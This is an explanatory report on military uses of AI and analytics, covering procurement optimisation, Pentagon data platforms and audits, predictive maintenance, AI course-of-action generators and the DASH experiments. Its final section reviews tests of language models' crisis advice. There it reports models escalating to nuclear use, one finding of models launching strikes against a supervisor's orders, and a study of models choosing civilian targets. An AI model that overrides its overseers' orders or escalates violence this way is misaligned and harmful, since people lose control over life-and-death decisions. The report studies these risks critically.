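| Purchase | Cost (millions) | Value in war X | Value in war Y | Value with 55% weight on X | Value with 45% weight on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | 60 | 90 | 30 | 63 | 57 |
| Spare parts | 40 | 40 | 50 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| Patrol vessels | 60 | 20 | 100 | 56 | 64 |

Interceptors and vessels together would cost 120 million, which is over the limit. With a 55 per cent weight on war X, interceptors and parts score 107.5, compared with 100.5 for vessels and parts. If the weight falls to 45 per cent, vessels and parts score higher, with 109.5 compared with 102.5.

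The software's arithmetic is exact both times. Spare parts are in the best package under either weight, so the ministry can buy them without settling which weight is right. How to spend the other 60 million depends entirely on a strategic judgement.

The weight given to each possible war should reflect both how likely it is and how bad it would be to lose. A warning model might help estimate the likelihood, but ministers should decide whether losing an island is worse than losing a shipping lane.

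An official could check all eight combinations of three items by hand. Forty items have more than a trillion combinations, so ministries need software, which makes it harder for them to see which assumption produced the answer.

### Testing whether a ranking is fragile

A sensitivity test reruns the model with different inputs to find out when the answer changes. In this example, it changes to interceptors when the weight on war X passes 50 per cent. Telling a minister this threshold is much more informative than saying only that interceptors came out ahead in the model, because the minister can then judge whether war X deserves that much weight.

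The recommendation can be just as sensitive to other inputs. At the 55 per cent weight, lowering the interceptors' value in war X from 90 to 77 would make the model recommend the vessels instead, and few experts could defend a score of 90 over 77. If the interceptors cost 61 million instead of 60, they and the parts would exceed the budget by a million. The model would then recommend the vessels and lose seven points of value, whereas a sensible official would look for another million.

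The totals also understate how much the choice matters. The two packages are only seven points apart on the weighted score, but that score is an average over two possible wars. In war X, interceptors and parts are worth 130 points, and vessels and parts only 60. In war Y, the figures are 80 and 150. The wrong choice therefore means 70 fewer points in either war.

A cautious minister might therefore buy the parts, half the interceptors and half the vessels. If half a purchase gives half the value, this mix would be worth 95 points in war X and 115 in war Y. Its weighted score at 55 per cent is 104, which is 3.5 points below the best package, but its worst outcome is much better. The model above cannot select this mix because it allows only whole purchases, and it would not select it even if halves were allowed, because it maximises the weighted average. Whether to maximise the average or protect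 against the worst case is another political decision, and an analyst may make it without noticing when writing the objective.

### The Army's vehicle model

The US Army's Capability Portfolio Analysis Tool (CPAT) is a full-scale example of such a model. *Maximizing the U.S. Army's Future Contribution to Global Security* describes how the Army and its contractors used it to plan investment in tanks and other fighting vehicles over 25 to 35 years. Melander, Henry and colleagues explain in *How CPAT "Thinks" From an Analyst Perspective* that it produces a detailed schedule for modernising or replacing vehicles. The version described in Sandia National Laboratories' 2015 presentation for an operations-research prize, *Maximizing U.S. Army's Future Contribution to Global Security*, had more than 40 business rules and 70,000 constraints.

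The presentation summarises the objective as maximising the area under a graph of performance over time, which favours early improvements. Over 30 years, an upgrade that adds 10 points from the first year contributes 300 points, while one that adds 15 from the twelfth year contributes 285. The early upgrade would score higher in the model, although a government that expected a war in year 20 should prefer the late one.

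Sandia National Laboratories' *Army Ground Combat Systems adopts Sandia tool for choosing future warfighting vehicles* describes analysts using CPAT to run what-if scenarios as budgets, technology and world events change.

It is much less clear whether CPAT changed what the Army bought. The general in charge of the Army's ground combat programmes credited it with billions of dollars in "cost avoidance", meaning spending that officials say would otherwise have happened. The figure therefore depends on what they assume the Army would have done without the model. No public account seems to identify a vehicle that the Army bought, delayed or cancelled because of CPAT or any similar model. Budget deliberations are confidential, so CPAT may have influenced purchases without any public record of it. But the praise comes from people who built or used the tool, so a buyer should treat it like a reference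 from a satisfied customer.

### Advana and the War Data Platform

A model of this kind needs data on money, stocks and equipment, which the Pentagon keeps in hundreds of separate systems. Advana, short for "advancing analytics", copies the data into one repository and converts them to a common format. By May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes from 437 systems, according to the Department of War (DoW) Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). In July 2026 the Department of War (2026) reported more than 700 data sources, although it may have counted them differently from the audit.

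The platform's managers struggled to keep up with this growth and paused expansion in 2024. In 2025 the Pentagon cancelled a planned competition for a $15 billion contract covering the platform and related AI work, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Split Advana Data Platform*. Officials told the inspector general that high turnover and staff shortages had contributed to weak controls.

In January 2026 Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, reorganised the programme. In his memo, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), he complained of a "complex technical and programmatic architecture" and created three teams. One runs the War Data Platform, which supplies shared data to other software, including AI agents. Another runs Advana for Financial Management, which supports the audit of the Pentagon's accounts. The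 third moves Advana's other applications to the new platform or closes them. Vincent's *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (2026) reports that Accenture won the main integration contract, worth more than $821 million over five years.

The inspector general's May 2026 audit is the best public evidence on the quality of the platform's non-financial data, such as those on logistics and readiness. Of the 387 non-financial systems, 78 had no agreement on who was responsible for sending accurate data. The platform also lacked general validation checks, which reject invalid entries such as dates in the wrong format. Managers had left these checks to each system's owners and users.

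The auditors examined controls but did not measure how many records were wrong. All three systems they studied closely had their own checks, so the data may be better than the missing controls suggest. The Pentagon's managers had argued that the requirements did not suit such a large, complicated platform, and 10 of the 12 recommendations remained unresolved when the audit was published.

The auditors also asked whether leaders used the data. More than six years into the work, staff for senior leaders could give only "limited examples" of leaders routinely using Advana's non-financial data. This finding is probably more informative than the number of petabytes, but it may be out of date if use has grown under the new structure.

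The platform looks stronger on financial reporting. In September 2026 the Department of War announced that an independent examination had found the platform's controls in this area well designed and effective from November 2025 to June 2026. A ministry might reasonably trust the platform to trace payments but check its missile counts by other means.

### The audit and the quality of the records

The Pentagon failed its annual financial audit in November 2026 for the ninth year in a row. The auditors could not get enough evidence to say whether the accounts were right, which does not mean that money was stolen. In a House hearing reported in the Subcommittee on Government Operations' *Hearing Wrap Up*, the deputy inspector general for audits cited more than $850 billion of unsupported adjustments (changes to the accounts without adequate documents to justify them) in just two quarters of fiscal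 2025.

Jules Hurst, the comptroller, said 14 of the department's 25 reporting entities had passed their audits, up from 11 the year before. Those 14 hold 56 per cent of its assets, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). However, UA.News' *Pentagon fails audit for ninth consecutive year*, which relays a report by Breaking Defense, counts only 12 clean opinions so far. It says the 56 per cent figure depends on four more, which the department expects by February 2027. The progress seems real, but the majority Hurst announced may include results auditors have not yet delivered.

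A model that recommends purchases needs accurate records of what the ministry already owns. *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* (Noury, 2025) reports that in the fiscal 2025 audit, the Pentagon could not verify the existence, completeness or value of the shared pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter. Nobody could reliably work out from those records how many more parts to buy.

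Small data-entry errors can distort military records. The Straits Times' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* describes Army staff typing the letter O instead of a zero in vehicle serial numbers. The maintenance system then registered a new vehicle, so the Army appeared to own more trucks than it did. Extra zeros in property records affected budgets more directly, because a base's recorded floor area influences how much repair money it receives.

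The Army found these mistakes after bringing its data together in a system called Army Fiscal Frontline, which came online in June 2026. This is good evidence for fairly simple analytics, because comparing two databases exposed errors that were not visible in either one alone, without sophisticated forecasting. The Army hopes to use machine learning to catch such mistakes as they happen, but has not yet done so.

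### Finding unspent money and usable munitions

When an official signs a contract, the government sets aside money to pay for it, known as an obligation. If the supplier delivers late, charges less than expected or goes out of business, the money can sit unspent for years. Software can list obligations with no recent payments so that officials can check whether the money is still needed. The Pentagon has used Advana for quarterly reviews of these dormant obligations.

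The software usually flags much more money than a commander can spend. Suppose it flags 100 million. Officials find that the government still owes 60 million of that, and that the legal period for new spending has ended for another 25 million. Only 15 million is available for something else. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 100 million, so a buyer should ask how much of the flagged money can be spent.

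GAMECHANGER, a tool on Advana, uses language processing to search the department's huge collection of policy documents. Officials can use it to find the rules that apply to a type of spending without knowing which directive contains them. This can save a lot of reading, but the tool cannot determine which of two conflicting rules applies.

Munitions records need similar care. The depot in the earlier example held 400 air-defence missiles, which would last 25 days at 16 a day. If 60 await repair and another 40 have passed their certified storage life, only 300 are ready to fire, and they will last less than 19 days. If a separate war plan reserves 100 of those, the supply falls to 12.5 days. A useful stock display therefore shows each missile's location, condition and planned use, and the dates of future deliveries. The inspector general said unreliable Advana data could affect decisions including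 those about munitions and the time needed to refill stocks.

### Predicting when parts will fail

The Pentagon was spending about $90 billion a year on weapon maintenance when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's spending auditor, published *Military Readiness* (2022). Crews mostly repaired equipment after it broke or serviced it on a fixed schedule. Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and past failures to estimate when a particular part will fail, so a crew can replace it shortly beforehand.

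To decide when to replace a part, crews can use the same threshold calculation that a ministry uses for a warning. But if three helicopters exceed the threshold for a new gearbox and the depot has only one gearbox, someone has to allocate it by deciding which helicopter matters most.

The Army told GAO that it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years. It also described how sensors detected a fault in an Apache gearbox that might have failed within hours, possibly saving two lives. The Navy told GAO that breathing problems and similar episodes among its fighter crews fell by about 80 per cent after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019. The Navy was also working on the problem in other ways, so the tool may explain only part of the fall.

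GAO found that the services generally had no measures that could prove such claims. Army officials said they lacked the data to show cause and effect. These forecasts are also hard to test in use. Once a mechanic removes a part early, it can no longer fail in service, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right unless a workshop examines the part. The DoD Office of Inspector General reported in 2022 that the department had no standard way even to tell which parts crews had removed because of a forecast.

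People can also ignore forecasts. In the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. In a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more prompts. The sailors' scepticism in the first trial was reasonable, and ordering them to follow the prompts would have removed a useful sign that something was wrong.

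Even a correct and trusted forecast that a part will fail is of little use without a replacement. Air Force officials told GAO that they had no additional spare parts to support predictive maintenance on the KC-135 tanker. Predictive maintenance can also increase demand for parts in the short term, because crews request new ones before the old ones have failed.

The services have made more progress in organising predictive maintenance than in showing its benefits. By January 2026 they had carried out 9 of GAO's 16 recommendations, and six of the seven still open concern measuring or monitoring results. Only the Navy has completed both the measuring and the monitoring recommendations for its own programmes. The January 2026 update seems to be the latest public check, as no later audit devoted to predictive maintenance has appeared.

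### Gaming the score and omitting what is hard to price

People adapt when their funding depends on a score. In the worked example, the patrol-vessel office could report the cost of its vessels as 40 million instead of the true 60 million. Interceptors and vessels would then fit within the budget, and at the 55 per cent weight they would score 119 points, compared with 107.5 for the option that wins when costs are reported honestly. The ministry would drop the spare parts it needs to keep its equipment running, and it would be 20 million over budget when the true cost emerged.

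A low estimate like this can come from optimism as easily as from dishonesty. The usual remedy is an independent estimate from people who do not benefit if the programme goes ahead. Reviewers can also compare an office's past estimates with the final costs.

A US federal office with money left in September, the last month of the fiscal year, may receive less the next year, so it has a reason to spend quickly. The economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week, and that the information-technology projects bought in that week were of lower quality. Software that identifies slow spenders could make this rush worse if managers use it mainly to punish them.

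GAO found a similar problem in maintenance, where the services base staffing partly on maintenance hours. A unit that saves hours through predictive maintenance therefore risks losing mechanics before it has cleared its backlog. The services responded with temporary exemptions that let units keep the saved hours for other work.

The financial audit has become a target of this kind. A clean opinion is a proxy for knowing what the department owns and spends, and Congress requires one by the end of 2028. Hurst told Vincent that the department could not repair all its old systems in two years. Instead, it is copying their data into the War Data Platform for auditors to test, and it will no longer treat the number of serious control weaknesses as a main measure of progress. This is a sensible way to meet the deadline and may produce better data, but the department could pass the audit while still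 using many of the systems that created the errors. Asif Khan of GAO told the House hearing that a clean opinion would be "only a first step", and that his office did not yet know enough to say whether the new approach would work.

The deadline also diverts effort from other data. In his memo, Feinberg assigned extra staff to the audit and ordered a review to close applications that did not support the audit or another critical use. Financial data already had validation checks that the logistics and readiness data lacked, and these priorities may widen the gap.

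Anything that nobody scores counts as zero in the model. The patrol vessels might reassure an ally in peacetime, but their score in the worked example does not include this benefit. At the 55 per cent weight, the vessels would need just over seven extra points to win. An analyst who cannot put a number on reassurance can still report this threshold, and the minister can then judge whether the benefit is that large.

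When services divide money by custom, they also submit low estimates and ignore what they cannot price, and no one has to write down the assumptions. A reviewer can at least test a model, provided they can see its inputs and have the authority to challenge them.

That authority is uncertain at the Pentagon. In a report of 30 November 2026, GAO found no document that gives the comptroller power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow the department's financial policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*. A financial oversight board had also been inactive since September 2025. The comptroller can now see many of the services' transactions on one screen, but may still need the defence secretary's help to change them.

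## Generating and comparing operational plans

An operational plan determines how a country uses the forces its budget pays for. Military staffs usually prepare several candidate plans, called courses of action, and compare them before the commander chooses one. AI tools can now produce candidates in seconds, but finding out which would work takes much longer.

### The planning sequence

Armies teach planning as a fixed sequence, although staffs who are short of time often run several steps at once.

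| Step | What the staff do | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the mission | Work out what the higher headquarters wants and what limits apply | Find doctrine and data, and extract tasks from orders |
| Develop courses of action | Devise several ways to carry out the mission | Propose routes, timings and combinations of units |
| Test them in a wargame | Play each one out against an officer acting as the enemy | Check movement and supply, and simulate the opponent |
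| Compare | Set out the strengths and risks of each | Score the options and show what would change the ranking |
| Decide | The commander chooses, changes or rejects a plan | Answer the commander's questions |
| Write orders | Tell each unit what to do, when and with what support | Draft the text and look for contradictions |

Suppose a battalion has orders to seize a hill. The orders do not mention the road to the hill, but the staff see that the battalion must secure it first. Planners call this an implied task. If the staff miss it, the rest of their planning will address the wrong problem.

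In the wargame, the staff make a move, the officer playing the enemy responds, and the staff respond again. They want to know who wins, but it is often more useful to learn when and why the plan fails. For example, the infantry might move beyond the range of its own artillery in the sixth hour. A tool that reports only a final score leaves this out.

Language models are best suited to the first and last steps, which are mostly reading and writing. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) found that Microsoft Copilot summarised a handbook and a mission report well but gave different suggestions when they repeated a conversation on another day. The version they tested is now old.

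### How a course-of-action generator works

Armed forces publish little about the planning systems they are building. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) therefore proposes a design based on public US Army doctrine. Park is a lieutenant colonel at South Korea's defence ministry. The paper contains no test results, but it explains clearly what each part of the system would do.

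The system first overlays maps of roads, rivers, high ground and weather. It then takes a template of how the enemy's doctrine arranges its forces, such as command posts on high ground and artillery behind hills, and fits it to the terrain. Reports from drones and other sensors are used to correct these positions, and an AI model estimates where unobserved units might be. The map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

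This convention is sensible, but the simulation that follows uses both kinds. An enemy that knows its doctrine is public may put its artillery somewhere its doctrine doesn't predict, and a plan can then depend on a dashed line that is wrong.

Next, the system generates courses of action. In the paper's example, a battalion must take a hill and a road. The ridges run across its path and favour the defenders, while the road runs in the direction of the attack. Park and colleagues claim that, given data on routes, enemy positions and friendly units, current AI can generate every possible option. That claim seems much too strong. If ten units can each take one of five routes at one of six starting times, there are about 590 trillion combinations. Software has to sample them, so the search method determines which plans people see.

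A simulated wargame then estimates each plan's chance of success and likely losses. The simulation gives each unit in a large formation a single number for its combat power and moves the unit across a grid, but it can represent individual vehicles in small formations.

A generator of this kind has three sorts of component, and a buyer should test each one separately.

- **Rule-based checks** reject plans that break a stated limit, such as a route that takes 65-tonne tanks over a 60-tonne bridge. They are reliable if someone has written the rule and the bridge data are right.
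- **Search and simulation** try many combinations and estimate how each would turn out. The estimates are only as good as the model of the battle.
- **Language-model text** covers extracting tasks from orders, suggesting ideas and explaining the result. A fluent explanation is no evidence that the system checked the bridge.

Testing friendly plans against the enemy's most likely course of action, as the proposed design does, is risky. Suppose plan P has an 80 per cent chance of success against that action and a 20 per cent chance against the main alternative, while plan Q has chances of 65 and 60 per cent. P wins the test, but if the enemy has a 40 per cent chance of choosing the alternative, P succeeds 56 per cent of the time overall and Q 63 per cent.

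### When the fastest route is not available

A hypothetical brigade has to drive 600 vehicles from a port to an ally's frontier. The planning software starts each route at 100 points and subtracts one point for every hour of travel and two for every 1% of vehicles likely to break down.

| Route | Hours | Breakdowns | Fuel needed (litres) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 24 | 3% | 150,000 | 70 |
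| Central | 30 | 5% | 220,000 | 60 |
| South | 40 | 4% | 190,000 | 52 |

The northern route scores much higher than the others, but it crosses a neighbouring country whose government has not agreed to let the brigade through. Once someone enters the need for that government's consent as a constraint, the software removes the northern route and recommends the central one. The central route needs more than the 200,000 litres of fuel the brigade has, so entering the fuel limit removes it too. This leaves only the slowest route, which scored worst.

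Before the constraints went in, the software was solving a problem in which borders were open and fuel was unlimited.

A language model's summary might well have described the northern route as "subject to host-nation consent". This would not have helped much, because the route would still have ranked first. A constraint affects the ranking only if the search or the rule-based checks use it.

The staff can also use the constraints to work out what to ask for. Two more tankers carrying 10,000 litres each would make the central route possible and save ten hours. The northern route would still match the southern one's score after an 18-hour wait, so the staff have reason to ask the foreign ministry whether the neighbour is likely to agree by then. A commander usually cannot obtain that consent alone.

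### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published unusually specific results from its tests of planning tools. In DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of short experiments in Las Vegas, programmers build tools alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft during a fight. The problems are tactical and take people minutes to solve, so they are far smaller than those in a campaign plan.

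In the first experiment in spring 2025, four company teams and one Air Force team worked with American and Canadian battle managers. The tools had to identify possible, permissible and desirable responses to something on the battlefield, from attacking it to rescuing it. The crews handled one scenario unaided and then a similar one with the tools. Henley's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025), reports that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the tools produced three times as many valid solutions, with an error rate similar to that of humans. Because the unaided scenario came first, practice may explain part of the improvement.

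In July 2025, six company teams and one military team took part in DASH-2, an Air Force experiment, using tools that matched weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and accuracy was on par with human performance. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

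Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiment, was more cautious. He said the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three, but that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud. This is the same kind of error as the missing fuel limit, and it is hard to spot because the weapon would be a reasonable choice on a clear day.

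Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from Claude's figures that the software produced options 400 times faster than humans. That comparison leaves out the time needed to check the options. If an officer spends one minute checking each of the ten options, generating and checking them takes just over ten minutes in total, and the speed advantage per option falls to about fivefold. That is still a large gain, but checking a vendor's 6,000 solutions at the same rate would take 100 hours.

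DASH-3, held in September 2025, required full courses of action and added British participants. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Ninety-seven per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the human plans.

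### Reconciling the results

Claude's complaint and the official claim about DASH-2 can both be true. Software can be as accurate as people and still produce many bad plans if people also produce many, and the 48 per cent figure in DASH-3 suggests that they sometimes do.

The 97 per cent is harder to interpret. It is the score of the best of several tools, and choosing the best after scoring tends to overstate its true rate. If seven tools each had a true rate of 90 per cent and judges scored 30 plans from each, the best score would typically be about 97 per cent by luck alone. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and Henley does not name the judges, give the number of plans, or report whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

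*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports further caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under time pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing, with about 20 pages of documents, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the text so its software could read them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

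Weather had also caused trouble in DASH-2. In DASH-3, organisers added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. It is therefore unclear from Henley's account whether the tools had overcome the problem Claude described.

The experiment probably suggests that well-prepared software can absorb and combine a new set of facts faster than stressed people can. This is useful in real crises, when staffs face unfamiliar facts and have little time. But the experiment did not compare the software with an experienced staff working on a familiar kind of problem with its own systems and data. "Viable" also means only that a plan could work, and the experiment did not show whether the viable machine plans would have won more battles than the viable human ones.

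The Air Force then combined three tools in its MASH experiment in May 2026. One identified objects, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions, but he did not report what share of the plans were viable.

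Errors can build up in a chain like this. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all three are right 73 per cent of the time. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of battle management. On the same assumptions, if each step were right 97 per cent of the time, all 13 would be right about 67 per cent of the time. Having people check the results between steps would improve these figures but use up some of the time saved.

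A later DASH, which the Air Force announced in September 2026, used harder problems. The rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force, changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund as saying that participants now face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. This test is more realistic but harder to score, and Henley gives no viability figures.

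### Thunderforge and AI wargames

Thunderforge is a Pentagon project for planning on a much larger scale. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, gave Scale AI a prototype contract to develop it with Anduril and Microsoft, according to DefenseScoop (2025). The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to Defense One (2025), the intended uses include campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment, and the contract's value was not public.

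The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. Scale AI promises that its agents will always work under human oversight, but this could mean anything from a planner checking every assumption to a commander approving the final briefing.

In June 2025, Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that an official called it the command's first use of online AI tools for this purpose. The article appeared before staff used the software in the exercise, so it could not show whether the plans improved. The announcements show what the Pentagon wanted from Thunderforge, but a buyer would need results from exercises like this one to judge it.

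The Air Force also wants AI players in its wargames. In November 2025, it asked companies for systems in which software agents could represent every entity in a game and play against people or each other. A year later, Eliahu Niewood, who directs the department's studies and analysis, said the Air Force planned to use the same tools for the American side and the enemy side. But he said the fog of war, or the confusion and missing information that commanders face, "is not something we really know how to incorporate" (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). He suggested AI personas of commanders might help.

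Using the same software for both sides is cheap and allows many more games, but the simulated enemy may overlook the same things as the planner. If the software ignores cloud when it chooses American weapons, it will probably do the same when it chooses Chinese ones, and no enemy move will expose the mistake. Niewood himself stressed that adversaries may think differently. Language models can also escalate simulated crises in ways a human opponent might not, so organisers should have people play some of the enemy turns.

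Running a wargame many times does not correct a wrong assumption about the enemy. The Cove, an Australian Army website, published an opinion piece about an imaginary AI adviser that wargames each plan tens of thousands of times and gives the commander solid advice on the odds. If a plan succeeds in 7,000 of 10,000 runs, the random error in that 70 per cent is only about one percentage point. But 70 per cent is the success rate against the simulated enemy, and the real one may behave quite differently.

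### Other ways generated plans go wrong

A long list of plans may offer little choice if they all share the same weakness. If software offers ten plans for the brigade's move that all use one bridge but leave at slightly different times, a 20 per cent chance that the enemy destroys the bridge is also a 20 per cent chance that the commander will have no usable plan. Adding a route over a second bridge that faces the same risk independently reduces that chance to 4 per cent, so two plans with different routes are more useful than ten that share one. The official DASH-2 account reports that machines generated 30 times more options than people did, but not how many of those options differed in important ways.

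Simulators can reward tactics that would fail in a real battle. Park and colleagues describe a game with 100 attacking units. If the software mixes units from different companies and separates platoon leaders from their soldiers, the game no longer represents real combat. A search program may well find that mixing units wins, because the simulator doesn't penalise the confusion this would cause. A simulation that ends after 72 hours can similarly favour a plan that uses up all the ammunition in hour 71.

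Staff can check whether the winning plan exploits a flaw in the simulator by identifying which feature gives it the advantage, then running the plan again with that feature restricted or in a different simulator. If the advantage disappears, the plan probably relied on a flaw. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, argues more broadly that commanders should not rely too heavily on metrics, and cites the "body count" of enemy dead that McNamara's Pentagon used in Vietnam.

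Finally, staff may stop developing plans of their own. A lieutenant who took part in DASH-3 called the AI's output "a solid starting point to build from". Using it this way makes sense when time is very short, but people who start from the same draft are likely to produce variations of it. The Cove's writer worries that a commander who has worked with an AI adviser for years may trust it over a young intelligence officer who arrived a few weeks ago. That officer might be the only person with a different idea of what the enemy will do.

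A simple precaution is to have two or three planners sketch an alternative before they see the machine's options. This also gives the staff a plan to compare with the software's and keeps them in practice. In DASH-2, people needed about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, and most headquarters could spare that long unless they were already under attack. A campaign plan would take much longer, but a one-page outline might be enough.

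### Which plans deserve a commander's time

A commander with half an hour can study perhaps three plans properly. If a tool produces 300 options for a problem, as the two fastest DASH-2 vendors' tools did on average, someone has to discard the other 297. Most of the decision is made during this filtering, and one wrong fuel figure can eliminate a good plan. Staff should review a random sample of the rejected plans as well as the best ones.

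A generated plan deserves the commander's attention if the staff can answer yes to four questions:

1. Have the people responsible for each hard limit confirmed it? The logistics officer should confirm the fuel, the legal adviser the rules of engagement, and the foreign ministry any consent from another country.
2. Does the plan differ from the others in a decision that matters, such as the route, the timing or the place of the main attack?
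3. Does it still work if the enemy takes its second most likely action, or if the least certain number turns out 20 per cent worse?
4. Can a planner explain, without reading out the software's text, why the plan is better than the staff's own and what would make it fail?

The 20 per cent figure is a rule of thumb, and a staff with good records should instead use the errors in its own past estimates.

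In the brigade example, the northern route fails the first question until the neighbour agrees. The southern route passes the first two but fails the third, because it needs 190,000 of the 200,000 litres available and the brigade would run out if it used just over 5 per cent more fuel than expected. With a 20 per cent margin, the southern route needs three more 10,000-litre tankers and the central route needs seven. The staff can then ask the commander whether arriving ten hours earlier by the central route is worth four extra tankers, which other units may also need.

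## Testing language models before asking for crisis advice

Researchers test a language model's crisis advice by giving it invented crises, usually many times over, and measuring how forceful its choices are, how much they vary and what makes them change. They seldom mark the advice right or wrong, because no record shows whether a government should answer a naval blockade with talks, a threat or an air strike, and experts often disagree.

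### How a test works

In a typical test, the researcher writes a one-page description of a crisis, such as a rival navy stopping three of a country's tankers. The model plays the country's leader or adviser and chooses from a list of actions ranging from doing nothing to launching a nuclear strike. The researcher repeats the question and scores each choice on a scale of escalation, meaning how far it raises the violence or the stakes. Some researchers also give people the same scenario.

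| Design choice | How it can distort the result |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A deadline, or a rule that rewards force, can produce forceful answers |
| Role | A model told to win as a leader may answer differently from one asked to advise |
| Menu or free text | A menu can leave out compromises; free text needs someone to interpret it |
| Number of runs | A few runs can miss rare but dangerous advice |
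| Escalation scale | An average can hide extreme answers |
| Human comparison | Matching people shows resemblance, which is different from good judgement |

A list of options also gives clues to what the researcher considers reasonable. If two of five options are nuclear, a model choosing at random would pick a nuclear option 40 per cent of the time.

If a model recommends a nuclear strike in 2 per cent of its answers, a researcher who asks five times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that advice. The researcher would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Average scores can also hide the advice. If talks score 0 and a nuclear strike scores 100, the model would average 2 points if it recommended talks in all its other answers. A model that always recommended a diplomatic protest worth 5 points would look more aggressive because its average would be higher.

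### The 2024 studies

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for this research, but developers have since replaced the models they tested, so their results are out of date. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run rival countries in a simulated world. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five escalated, sometimes suddenly. The models chose peaceful actions more often, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones.

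Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China crisis scenario with no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed.

Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not fix it.

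### How far newer models escalate

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 options, described only in words, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

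In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

Deadlines made a large difference to GPT-5.2. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, and won six of eight with one. Payne's scale, which the models did not see, puts the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and all-out war at 1,000. GPT-5.2's typical peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. In two of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 launched its biggest attack just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down.

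Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulates accidents raised that choice to all-out war.

The game's rules help explain the 95 per cent figure. The side that acts more forcefully gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game, so restraint tends to lose. The figure is therefore a weak guide to how often these models would recommend nuclear use to a real government. The deadline result is more useful because acting forcefully was an advantage in both sets of games. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

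Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined which targets language models choose to attack. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which are now old models. In each of 90 simulations, six copies of one model ran six unnamed countries for 14 turns, and each copy chose three actions a turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The law of war forbids such attacks under the principle of distinction, which requires armed forces to distinguish between civilian and military targets.

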